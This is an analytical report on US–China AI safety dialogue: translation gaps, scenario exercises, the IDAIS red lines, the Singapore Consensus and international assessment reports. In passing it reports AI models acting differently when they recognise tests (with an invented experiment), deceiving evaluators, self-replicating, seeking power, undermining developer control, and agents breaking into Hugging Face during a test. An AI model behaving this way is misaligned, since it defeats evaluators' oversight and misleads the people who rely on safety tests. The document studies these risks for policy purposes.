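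Some terms have no counterpart in the other language. In American usage, a "decision point" is a moment at which a commander expects to make a key decision. The Chinese group could offer only "decision-making", a process that runs from receiving orders to deciding what the troops will do, so a rule that put a human at every decision point would be hard to apply in Chinese.

*AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (Yaqi Li, China Focus, 2026) argues that the glossary lets two regulatory systems communicate accurately about the same things without harmonising policy. That seems right for military AI. The essay also says the glossary defines terms like "frontier model" more precisely than either government does, but the American list has no entry for that term and takes many of its definitions from the US government. Officials preparing for talks about the most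 capable commercial systems will find the glossary less useful than officials who deal with drones will.

### Safety, security and super intelligence

English speakers usually distinguish safety, which concerns accidents, from security, which concerns attacks. Chinese has one word for both, *anquan* (安全), which is also the word used in "national security". Translators have to choose between the two English words, and they do not always choose the same one. The 2024 glossary translates a Chinese phrase about weapons as "secure, reliable, manageable", but its loss-of-control entry uses "safe, reliable, and controllable" for AI technology in general. In the Tsinghua CISS original, both passages use the same three Chinese adjectives. An English reader could easily conclude that Beijing had changed its position.

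Translating *anquan* as "safety and security" avoids choosing between the two English words but leaves open what the Chinese term covers. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge whose English version promised "AI safety and security". Some Western researchers saw this as a surprising degree of consensus. Alex Colville, writing for the China Media Project, thinks they read too much into it. Ten of the signatories had contributed to standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China released a few months later. The standards list 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top, and require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. One set of sample questions treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

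Colville's evidence shows that a Chinese safety test can be largely a test of political obedience, but not that Chinese officials use *anquan* only in that sense. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which Li Qiang quotes in the glossary, warns of systems that copy themselves, acquire resources and compete with humans for control. It is less clear how much weight Beijing gives this warning. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledges the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but gives it medium-to-low priority because it considers the danger unlikely in the near term.

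American usage has also changed. The Trump administration has avoided the word "safety" and in June 2025 renamed the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI. According to China Focus, "safety" implies a risk that countries share, while "security" implies an advantage over rivals. If so, a translator who renders *anquan* as "security" to please Washington may make a cooperative Chinese proposal sound competitive.

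In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments used different names for AI. As quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese State Council's English text uses "AI" in both places. Trump had said on social media that he disliked the term AI, and "super intelligence" was his replacement. But to most researchers, superintelligence means a system far more capable than any human. A reader who knew only that meaning would think the incident channel excluded every chatbot and drone now in use.

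The White House said the two leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson was more guarded, saying that China "respects their choice of the term" and that further exchanges could seek consensus as the technology develops, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). Beijing continued to use the term "AI". The arrangement resembles the parallel glossaries, except that neither government published a definition.

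The texts also differed on the date of the next exchange, which the White House promised "by November 2026" and Beijing "in November 2026". A mid-November meeting would have been on time in Beijing's version and arguably late in the White House's. Neither difference prevented an agreement, but the name could matter more if one side wanted to argue after an incident that the channel didn't cover it.

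### An algorithm kills a pilot

Experts can also test the meaning of a principle by applying it to an imaginary accident. Shortly before the May 2024 track-two meeting in Thailand, a former senior US official anonymously described to DefenseScoop one such exercise from earlier sessions. In the role-play, one country's weapon hit another country's aircraft and killed the pilot. The organisers gave the countries invented names such as Green-Land and Blue-Land. The weapon's owner had to show that it had not meant to attack and that the algorithm had made a mistake.

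The participants quickly saw that nobody would believe the attack was an accident, because in a tense relationship each military would assume that the other had acted on purpose. A principle such as "weapons must remain safe and controllable" would not help after the accident, because a government that had attacked deliberately would endorse it too. To be believed, a country would need evidence from before the accident, such as the safety standards it had followed and enough openness about how it had prepared the weapon.

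The former official called the exercise "a big eye-opener for the Chinese", who had preferred to discuss broad principles. This is one anonymous American's account, with no Chinese account to compare it with, and the American side had designed the scenario partly to make this point. But the argument applies to an American denial as much as to a Chinese one, regardless of who was surprised.

The group then drafted guidelines for testing and evaluating military AI, including standards for investigating accidents. Neither country was likely to let the other's investigators in, so the experts looked for a way for one country to trust the other to find the cause and keep the weapon out of use until it had fixed the fault. Such a standard is much closer to an obligation than "safe and controllable" because it specifies who must act, what they must do and when the duty ends.

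The former official recalled that, during a discussion of acceptable error rates, a Chinese participant proposed "a 75% safety level", perhaps as a joke, and the Americans were appalled at a one-in-four risk of an accident. Such a percentage means little until someone specifies what it counts. One accident in four missions would be intolerable, but a sensor that misses a quarter of distant objects might be usable if a person checks the rest.

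Chinese and European experts followed a similar path in four meetings that Tsinghua CISS held in 2024 and 2025 with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva. They first sorted risks into categories and then worked through cases, including one in which a military AI system misidentifies civilian ships. Despite this work on scenarios, the resulting proposals in Tsinghua CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) remain general: reduce bias, improve reliability and share information about incidents.

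### Where the documents overlap

Researchers can compare what governments and companies have written instead of asking experts what their countries think. For *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American. They included regulations, technical standards, company white papers and reports on new models. Researchers fluent in Chinese and English read each document line by line in the original and marked 430 passages. They assigned these to categories of risk or governance adapted from a Georgetown University taxonomy.

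Two of the researchers then separately rated the overlap on each topic and settled their disagreements by discussion. They rated the overlap "strong" if most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" if there was some agreement but also important differences, and "weak" if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
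| Strong | Users lack information about a system; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing stakeholders together |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; models that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

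Agreement is strongest on matters that hardly anyone would dispute, such as making systems reliable and consulting stakeholders. There is less agreement on measures that would cost somebody money or reduce their power, such as liability and controls on computing power. The study is therefore more useful for choosing an easy opening topic than for predicting a treaty, and Siddiqui and colleagues warn that dialogue is not necessarily most valuable where there is common ground.

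The team reviewed difficult cases together and an editor checked samples, but it did not formally measure reliability, meaning how often people working separately put a passage in the same category. It is therefore hard to know whether another team would have rated a "moderate" topic as "weak". The lead author works at the Safe AI Forum, which organises dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists. This is a reason to want an independent check, though it does not make the ratings wrong.

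The documents' age is probably a bigger problem. Nine documents from the US executive branch supply 161 of the 189 American passages, and the study relies heavily on President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so some of the American half of the overlap is no longer policy. The Chinese half may have grown. Siddiqui and colleagues found only some concern in Chinese documents about models that copy themselves or evade human control, but the later governance framework describes these risks explicitly.

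A more basic objection is that two governments can use the same words for different purposes. In one example from the study, both countries worry about AI and dangerous chemicals, but a Chinese state-linked institute tested for them under "content security", in the same group as gambling and pornography. The Biden order focused on how much a model would add to what a would-be weapon-maker could already find on the internet. The Chinese test checks whether a model has produced forbidden text, and the American one checks whether it has made an attack easier, so a model could pass either test and fail the other. The "strong" rating on transparency also rests partly on a Chinese standard on generative AI from February 2024, apparently an early version of the rules that Colville describes as a tool of political control.

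Dong Ting, a member of the Chinese glossary group, takes the objection further in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025), arguing that defining AI risk has become a form of international competition. In Dong's account, talk of existential risk from frontier models makes American companies look like both the danger and the indispensable partners in controlling it, while Beijing's phrase "global public good" challenges Western dominance of the subject. Dong concludes that a unified framework is neither achievable nor necessary, and that countries should instead manage their different ideas of risk.

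States do not need the same motives to keep an agreement. One state might want to stop a chatbot from explaining nerve agents because it fears terrorism, and another because it controls all sensitive information, but both could require developers to block the same answers. Different aims become a problem when they lead to different decisions about the same case. Negotiators can look for such cases in advance. This is a better test of an agreed text than counting the words that two sets of documents share.

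### An illustration: from a test result to a clause

Some AI models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. The example below shows how that finding might get from a laboratory into a diplomatic text. The experiment, its figures and the clause are invented.

1. Researchers give a model 1,000 requests that look like an exam and 1,000 that look like ordinary use. It breaks a safety rule in 2% of the exam-like cases and 9% of the ordinary ones, and its written reasoning often mentions that a request is probably a test. The result applies to one version of one model. It also leaves some doubt about the cause, because the two sets of requests may differ in other ways.
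2. An intermediary tells a ministry that *some AI models behave better when they recognise a test*. An official can remember this sentence, but it omits the figures, the name of the model and the doubt about the cause. "Recognise" may also suggest a conscious mind trying to deceive its examiners, which the experiment did not show.
3. The official concludes that *a passed safety test is weak evidence of how a model will behave in use*. Now there is something to act on. However, the experiment concerned a model's willingness to break a rule, and the sentence covers every kind of safety test, including tests of whether a model is able to design a weapon. How much weaker the evidence has become is also missing.
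4. A translator puts the sentence into Chinese. *Shibie* (识别), to identify, would suit "recognise" well. *Yishi* (意识), awareness or consciousness, is riskier because it forms part of the word for "self-awareness" in China's governance framework, so the finding could read as a claim about machines waking up. "Safety test" becomes an *anquan* test, which for a Chinese regulator may include the political questions. The sentence now also covers a model that is careful about Taiwan in front of the regulator and careless afterwards.
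5. A diplomat looks for existing language and finds a measure in the Chinese loss-of-control entry. In English, developers "will be required to conduct regular testing" for that risk. The Chinese has no word for "will be required to" and simply has developers testing regularly. Chinese policy documents often leave out the "must", so the English may convey the intention, but a lawyer comparing the two texts would have to ask. American negotiators would resist a requirement anyway, since CAISI's agreements with the labs are voluntary.

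The two sides might agree on this clause: *Each side will encourage developers of advanced AI to test regularly for loss of control, and to check whether a system behaves differently when it recognises a test.* Both governments could probably accept it, and the researchers would recognise their finding in it, but it would not oblige developers to make tests realistic or to delay a release if a system fails the check. "Loss of control" would also still mean two different things. A stronger version could have the labs compare their methods, but they would then have to reveal how they disguise their tests. Other developers could train their models to recognise the disguised tests, which would make the disguises much less useful.

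## Scientific consensus: expert statements and government-mandated reports

Even when a single laboratory's finding is clearly explained, an official will want to know whether other scientists agree before acting on it. Researchers can organise their own meeting and sign a statement, or governments can commission them to assess the evidence. A self-organised group can ask for whatever its members want, but no government has promised to listen. A commissioned group has a government audience from the start, but governments usually don't want it to tell them what to do.

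### Are AI researchers an epistemic community?

In a 1992 article in the journal *International Organization*, the political scientist Peter Haas defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share:

- values that give them a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes a problem and what would reduce it
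- standards for judging whether a claim is true
- a policy aim

A network needs all four. Economists don't qualify as a group because they want different policies, even though they share methods. Campaigners for the same policy may not qualify either, since they may have no common way of testing their claims.

Haas thought such a network was most likely to influence states when its experts agreed, when some of them had regular access to decision-makers or held government posts, and when leaders were uncertain, often after a shock. In his best-known case, the cleanup of the Mediterranean, marine scientists helped win over governments such as Algeria's and Egypt's, partly by working inside their ministries.

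Leaders are clearly uncertain about AI, and events have shocked them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a test. Xiao cites the incident as a reason for Washington and Beijing to talk. Researchers' access to officials varies by country. Several Chinese scientists in this field advise their government, while in Washington the head of CAISI lost the post because of a past job at Anthropic.

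When the first government-commissioned report on AI safety appeared in May 2024, The Independent reported that its experts disagreed about what AI could already do, how it would develop and how likely extreme risks such as loss of control were. An official who dislikes a policy can therefore usually find a qualified expert who thinks the danger it addresses is small or distant.

Researchers also lack a good way to settle these disagreements. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes AI auditing as immature. Developers game new benchmarks or soon reach the top scores, some models recognise when they are being tested, and laboratory results are a poor guide to what a system can do in the real world. Seismologists who disagreed about detecting small explosions could set some off and check their instruments, but nobody can run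 a comparable experiment on whether a future system will escape human control.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request for the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Because they did not request a slowdown itself, employees could sign even if they disagreed about the danger or about whether to use those tools.

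AI researchers as a whole are not an epistemic community in Haas's sense, because they share neither a view of the danger nor a reliable way to test it. A smaller network of scientists who worry about catastrophic risks comes closer. It may not need to convince the whole field, since the American arms controllers of the 1960s were also divided. But the agreement among its members partly reflects who accepts the invitation, so officials should give it less weight.

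### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

This network's main forum is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Four computer scientists started the series in October 2023: Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua (a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu), and the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua. The Safe AI Forum organises the meetings. Participants talk for up to three days and sign a statement. At several meetings, they have also presented the statement to officials.

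The table's information on the first four meetings comes from IDAIS's own record, *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. Its information on the fifth comes from Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

| Meeting | Who signed | What they asked for | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | About 20 people, including the four founders, Max Tegmark of MIT, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an OECD official | A third of AI research budgets for safety; a global network of safety institutions | A joint request from Chinese and Western scientists, with a spending figure |
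| Beijing, March 2024 | About 25, including Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Fu Ying, Xue Lan, the head of Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research | Five red lines; registration of the largest models; global standards backed by access to markets | Specific things that no AI system should do |
| Venice, September 2024 | Just over 30, including former Irish president Mary Robinson, Sam Bowman of Anthropic and an official from a Singaporean agency | An international body for safety authorities; proof of safety from developers; independent research funds | Early-warning thresholds, and methods for states to check each other's claims |
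| Shanghai, July 2025 | Just over 30, including Hinton, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and two staff of CAICT, a Chinese state think tank | Compulsory safety evaluations and monitoring; red lines that others can verify; systems that are safe by design | Evidence that existing systems sometimes undermine their developers' control |
| London, April 2026 | The four founders and other scientists | Protection for infrastructure; legal thresholds for testing and delaying models; compulsory screening of DNA orders | A focus on criminals and terrorists, and a forecast with a date |

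These are mostly track-two meetings, but the one in Venice was closer to track 1.5 because a serving Singaporean official signed its statement.

The scientists have dealt with their disagreement about timing in different ways. In Beijing they warned of catastrophic risks "within our lifetimes". In the Venice text, which Gardels reproduces in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, they put the arrival of AI that surpasses human intelligence in the coming decades, added that many experts expect it imminently, and called on states to prepare either way. Scientists who expected such systems in 2027 could therefore sign alongside those who expected them in 2050. In London they made a riskier forecast, that non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. Officials will be able to judge by April 2027 whether they were right.

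Each of the first three statements addressed funding. In 2023, the signatories wanted leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, an announcement by Russell's research centre at Berkeley. By the Venice statement, this had become a long-term target for independent funds, and the London statement omits it. Casper and Mindermann report that investment in AI capabilities still outpaces safety work. On a panel in New Delhi in February 2026, the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, cited a more modest precedent, recalling that the Human Genome Project devoted 3% of its early research budget to studying potential harms. The panel is transcribed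 in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026).

Gardels, who co-founded the institute that hosted the Venice meeting, calls the signatories "disinterested scientists". That is too generous, because Bowman signed there as a member of Anthropic's staff and Tang Jie as Zhipu AI's chief scientist. Their presence is useful, since company scientists see models before anyone else. The absence of anyone from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or DeepSeek on the signatory lists for 2023 to 2025 is a more serious weakness.

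### The red lines agreed in Beijing

The March 2024 meeting produced the best-known of the five statements. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the signatories proposed these limits, as a list that later meetings would extend:

- Replication or improvement: no system should be able to copy or improve itself, or create another at least as capable, unless humans explicitly approve and help.
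- Power seeking: no system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
- Weapons: no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- Deception: no system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about its likelihood or capability of crossing any of the other lines.

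The limits on replication, cyberattacks and deception apply to what a system can do, even if it never does it. A model that could carry out a devastating cyberattack but always refused would still violate the limit. This strict standard makes sense for a technology that thieves can steal and users can modify. The limit on power seeking, by contrast, depends on what a system does and on the word "unduly", for which the scientists gave no test. The limit on deception protects the others, because a developer cannot show that a model complies with them if the model can deceive its evaluators.

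The scientists also outlined how to enforce the lines. Governments would register models and training runs above a certain size or capability, and developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines. International auditors would check each country's regulations, and access to global markets would depend on the result. The United States and China would therefore have to let outsiders judge their laws and accept trade restrictions if those laws failed.

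Some AI systems may already have crossed a red line. In Shanghai, the scientists wrote that certain systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' safety efforts. In London, they wrote that frontier systems could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. Neither statement settles this, because nobody has specified how often a system must deceive people to do so "consistently", or how much help with a weapon is "substantial". In July 2026, Casper and Mindermann still listed "clear, operationalizable red lines" for loss of control as a research priority.

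### London, in English and Chinese

The London scientists were somewhat more specific, proposing measures that a ministry could start on. They want governments and developers to set cyber capability thresholds that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay, under "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They also want developers to give trusted defenders early access to new models so the defenders can fix weaknesses before attackers find them.

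Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, need different treatment because a developer cannot recall them. The scientists suggest filtering dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data, but admit that this would only slow its spread. The legal compact they request would be a big change for American companies, whose agreements with CAISI are voluntary, while the rules they request for open-weight models would heavily affect China, whose companies publish many of the best ones.

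Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains both the English original and the official Chinese translation. The main recommendations match, but some details differ. The stakes are "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" in the English text but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the Chinese. The English text calls some damage from cyberattacks "likely", while the Chinese calls it hard to avoid.

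A discrepancy in a footnote could matter more than the differing figures, which look like slips. In the English text, non-state actors include individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that have the intent and capacity to misuse AI. In the Chinese text, they are actors without a government's authorisation. If a ministry hired a private company to attack a foreign power grid, the English definition could cover the company as a non-governmental entity, but the Chinese definition would exclude it because it had a government's authorisation. Two governments that promised to act together against non-state hackers would need to know whether the promise covered their own contractors.

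### Traces in official texts

The closest match to the red lines in an official document is in the Seoul Ministerial Statement of May 2024, issued two months after the Beijing meeting. In it, 27 countries and the European Union recognised that severe risks could come from systems able to evade human oversight, including by deception or by replicating "without explicit human approval or permission". The wording in the Beijing text is "without explicit human approval and assistance". The similarity suggests borrowing but does not prove it. The ministers used the term "autonomous replication and adaptation", which researchers who test models had introduced in 2023, so both groups may have drawn on the same earlier work. The ministers also described a risk rather than proposing a prohibition, as the scientists had, and China was not among the 27 countries.

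After the Venice meeting, Zhang said in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements as a "critical and credible source of references" for policies and regulations. Zhang helped found the dialogues and did not name any law or document, so the claim needs checking before anyone treats it as evidence that governments used the statements.

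The Chinese governance framework shows some similarity between Beijing's concerns and the scientists'. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records that in July 2026 Xi called for measures "to forestall loss of control". MIRI, an American institute that warns of human extinction from AI, collected such remarks to show that China is willing to coordinate, so it had a reason to pick the most encouraging ones.

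Chinese leaders could have got these ideas from people outside the dialogues. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter on the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, reports that one speaker, Zheng Nanning, warned about losing control of self-improving AI. Zheng had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, and he is not on any of the dialogues' published signatory lists from 2023 to 2025. Hinton also discussed AI safety privately with Chinese officials during the conference, so by then officials were hearing similar warnings from several sources.

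Outside government, the World Economic Forum (2025) proposed its own red lines for AI behaviour and credited the Beijing statement with a similar concept. The Forum's examples, such as unauthorised self-replication and help with weapons of mass destruction, overlap closely with the scientists' list.

Supporters have had less success with binding rules. CADE's *Global initiative calls for binding AI red lines by 2026* reports that Nobel laureates, former heads of state and researchers including Hinton and Bengio launched a Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. On 24 September 2026, three civil society groups, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, were still urging governments in their *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Such a limit had been part of the first red line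 in Beijing two and a half years earlier. Neither government announced one when Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel in September 2026.

### The Singapore Consensus

Scientists agree more easily on research priorities than on prohibitions. In April 2025 Singapore's government brought together more than 100 experts from 11 countries, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an account by the Singaporean hosts. The experts agreed on priorities for technical research, known as the Singapore Consensus. The consensus covers only general-purpose AI, such as language models, according to The Decoder's *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems*. The experts divided the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after their release.

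In early 2026 Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, named an update as a priority for the year, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. More than 100 participants from 13 countries met on 18 and 19 May and published a second edition in July. All four founders of IDAIS sat on its steering committee, so the two processes do not provide independent evidence of agreement.

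The Singapore process includes people whom IDAIS has mostly missed. Contributors in 2026 included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, and of Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group. Officials from Britain, Japan, South Korea, India and the EU also took part, all in a personal capacity, which makes the process a multi-country example of track 1.5. Nobody from CAISI or any other US agency is on the list of contributors.

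The writers drafted a text based on existing reports and research agendas, then revised it over several rounds of comments to keep the points of broad agreement. This is a sensible way to produce a common text, but it leaves no record of who objected to what.

The second edition adds a fourth area of research, societal resilience, meaning the ability to withstand accidents and attacks that prevention fails to stop. Casper and Mindermann attribute the addition to the rise in real incidents. They report, for instance, that new models had increased the number of weaknesses found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, which can act on other computer systems without waiting for a person. They include least privilege, which means giving an agent no more access than its task requires, and interruptibility, which means that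 a person can stop it.

Casper and Mindermann argue that rivals would lose little by sharing much of this research, just as Boeing and Airbus share safety information while competing for customers. The argument works best for tests and incident reports. It is weaker for research that would also help a competitor build a more useful product, such as research on making agents reliable.

The Consensus is so broad that it is less useful to anyone with a limited budget. A note for policymakers lists several urgent priorities in each of seven areas, from cyberattacks to mental health, which gives little help to a funder who can afford only three projects. Singapore's government supports the Consensus, as expected, since it helps to write it. Teo told the New Delhi panel that Singapore funds research on responsible AI under a national plan, but did not say that the Consensus had changed how it spends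 the money.

### Boundary organisations and the International AI Safety Report

A boundary organisation works between science and policy, and is accountable to governments for fulfilling its mandate and to scientists for meeting their standards of evidence. The Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS, does not fit this definition because governments have no formal say in its work.

In a 2003 article on science and sustainable development, David Cash and colleagues proposed three tests for information that passes between experts and decision-makers. It should be credible, meaning that the evidence and arguments are sound; salient, meaning that it is relevant to the decisions people face; and legitimate, meaning that the process was fair and respected the values and interests of everyone involved. Improving one can weaken another. For example, involving more governments may make a report more legitimate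 but less clear, as they argue over its wording.

The International AI Safety Report is the most established attempt to meet these tests for AI. Britain announced it as a "State of the Science" report at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. It was renamed the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety (*30 countries to contribute to international scientific report on advanced AI safety*) and later took its present name. An interim edition came out before the Seoul summit in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

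Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a representative to an advisory panel for the latest edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Bengio chaired the report, more than 100 experts contributed, and Britain's AI Security Institute provided the secretariat. The senior advisers included Hinton, who has warned of human extinction, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who is sceptical of such forecasts. The nominees could advise on the text, but the independent experts "collectively had full discretion" over its content (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026).

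Member governments of the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, approve its summary for policymakers line by line. In contrast, governments can object to a sentence in the AI report but cannot delete it. The drawback is that no government has accepted the findings as its own, so a diplomat cannot hold another country to them.

In New Delhi, Bengio described the writers' rule that scientists advising policymakers should claim only what they are sure of and work in groups, because each of them has biases that others can catch. The rule helps credibility but favours well-established findings in a field where evidence dates quickly. The writers have tried to compensate by publishing updates between editions and, in 2026, by using OECD scenarios to discuss possible futures.

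Relevance is harder to judge. Teo warned the same panel that ministers in Southeast Asia would lose interest if the discussion felt "too theoretical". Teo said they are most upset by AI-generated images that target women and children, followed by cyberattacks. The report does cover such harms, along with job losses and threats to human autonomy. Nelson, one of its senior advisers, gave this breadth as the reason for staying involved. The IDAIS signatories would probably prefer a narrower report on catastrophic risks, but it would probably please these ministers less.

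### The United Nations panel

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, after outside organisations lobbied for such a body. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel and the safety report serve similar purposes, but governments have a larger formal role in the panel.

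| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The Bletchley summit of 2023 | A General Assembly resolution |
| Appointment | Governments nominate advisers; independent experts write | The secretary-general proposes members after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years |
| Mandate | Capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, excluding military uses |
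| Output | A long scientific report, with updates between editions | An annual summary report for the UN's Global Dialogue |
| Policy advice | No recommendations | "Policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" |

All 193 member states can vote on the UN panel's members, including many that have never taken part in an AI summit or had a representative on the safety report's advisory panel. This should give the UN panel greater legitimacy, though not with the US government. The General Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Tanner and colleagues record that the United States took part only at working level in the first Global Dialogue in July. Its representative, a White House science adviser, talked about AI adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty.

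The panel also has to satisfy readers who want different things. In the consultations before the Dialogue, governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with the skills and equipment to use AI) first. Most other groups put safety first. If the panel concentrated on catastrophic risks, it would neglect what its own appointing body had asked for. The safety report can concentrate on risks because governments commissioned it for that purpose. The panel also cannot help governments negotiating over autonomous weapons, because its scope excludes military uses.

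### Should scientists offer policy options?

Bengio would like to fill a gap in the safety report. He told the New Delhi panel that there is "a step in between" a scientific assessment and a political decision. Scientists, economists and social scientists could set out several reasonable policies, including doing nothing, and describe the likely consequences of each without recommending one. Ministers would still choose between competing values and interests, but with something more usable than a summary of research.

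Digital Watch's summary of the session also attributes this proposal to Nelson, but the transcript does not support that. Nelson defended the existing limit, arguing that because states have different policies and concerns, the report should establish what scientists know and leave governments to decide what to do about it. Each section already ends by briefly noting the findings' policy implications. Nelson hoped the evidence would give politicians "stronger political spines" and wanted guardrails and regulation to follow. Both of them want governments to act, so their disagreement is about who should draft the options.

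Ministries with few technical staff would benefit most from Bengio's proposal. Teo's government can turn a finding about AI agents into a testing standard, but many others would struggle to. Without a range of options from scientists, these ministries may rely on the companies that sell the systems. The IPCC's record is somewhat encouraging, because it has assessed ways of cutting emissions for decades without telling any country which to adopt.

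Bengio's own standard of evidence would rule out much of the new material. Scientists can be reasonably confident in reporting that a model passed a test, but they are much less sure what would happen if governments delayed every powerful model by three months, because no government has tried it. The choice of which options to list is also political. A list that included a ban on open-weight models would alarm Beijing, and one that left it out would look timid to many of the IDAIS signatories. Governments that disliked the list could stop nominating advisers, and the report would lose some of the legitimacy that makes its findings useful.

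A separate document, with different authors, would reduce that danger. The Singapore Consensus already includes a short version of such a document, a note for policymakers that sorts research priorities by policy area, although its writers insist that it is "not a policy document". The IDAIS statements go much further and make demands. Bengio has signed all of them while chairing the safety report, so a sceptical official could fairly ask whether his views affect the report's conclusions. The nominated panel, the range of senior advisers and the rule against recommendations are partial safeguards.

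Other people can build policy proposals on the report in the meantime. Xiao uses its classification of risks to suggest an agenda for the US–China talks:

- On misuse, the two governments could start with cyberattacks and biological threats, agree which infrastructure needs protection, and cooperate against AI-enabled fraud.
- On malfunctions, they could compare methods of evaluation, testing before release and incident reporting, through a joint technical group that meets regularly.
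- On systemic risks, they could discuss protecting children and helping workers whose jobs change. Xiao thinks this may be the least politically sensitive part.

IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions* gives the report's first category as malicious use, which could include a government's own cyberattacks or propaganda. Xiao narrowed this to misuse by non-state actors. The London scientists also chose the narrower wording, which lets both delegations begin with criminals and terrorists and avoid accusing each other. But some of Xiao's proposals would also restrain governments, and each government would have to decide whether its own hackers could attack a power station on the protected list.

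## Intermediary organisations: their work, funding and independence

A typical dialogue lasts a few days, and months may pass before the next one. Between meetings, small organisations do much of the work of choosing participants, drafting a text for them to debate, raising money and explaining the results to officials who did not attend. Their staff also follow the other country's policy documents and teach diplomats enough about AI to take part in a negotiation.

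### Four organisations

Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, works with both technical experts and government officials. Its founder, Brian Tse, was once an investment banker at J.P. Morgan, according to SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), a short biography from a Singaporean conference. Tse later advised OpenAI on how to release early language models such as GPT-2. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview, Tse says Concordia sits on national standards committees and advises government bodies, helps AI companies write safety frameworks, and brings Chinese and foreign experts together.

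Much of Concordia AI's output explains China to foreigners. *The State of AI Safety in China* (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024) records that Concordia briefed more than a dozen organisations, including Brookings and Google DeepMind, on the report's previous edition. Concordia's newsletter then had just over 700 subscribers in AI labs, governments, think tanks and the press. Concordia has since moved into testing. It wrote a framework for managing severe risks with the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, and in July 2026 it launched the second version of a platform that monitors the risks of leading models. The next month, its *AI Safety in China* reported that several models had crossed a key threshold.

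Zhou and colleagues, all Concordia staff, write that no government or political group funds the organisation. They also disclose, as a potential conflict of interest, that it has taken consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. They don't name the companies, so readers can't tell whether Concordia's clients include developers whose models it now tests.

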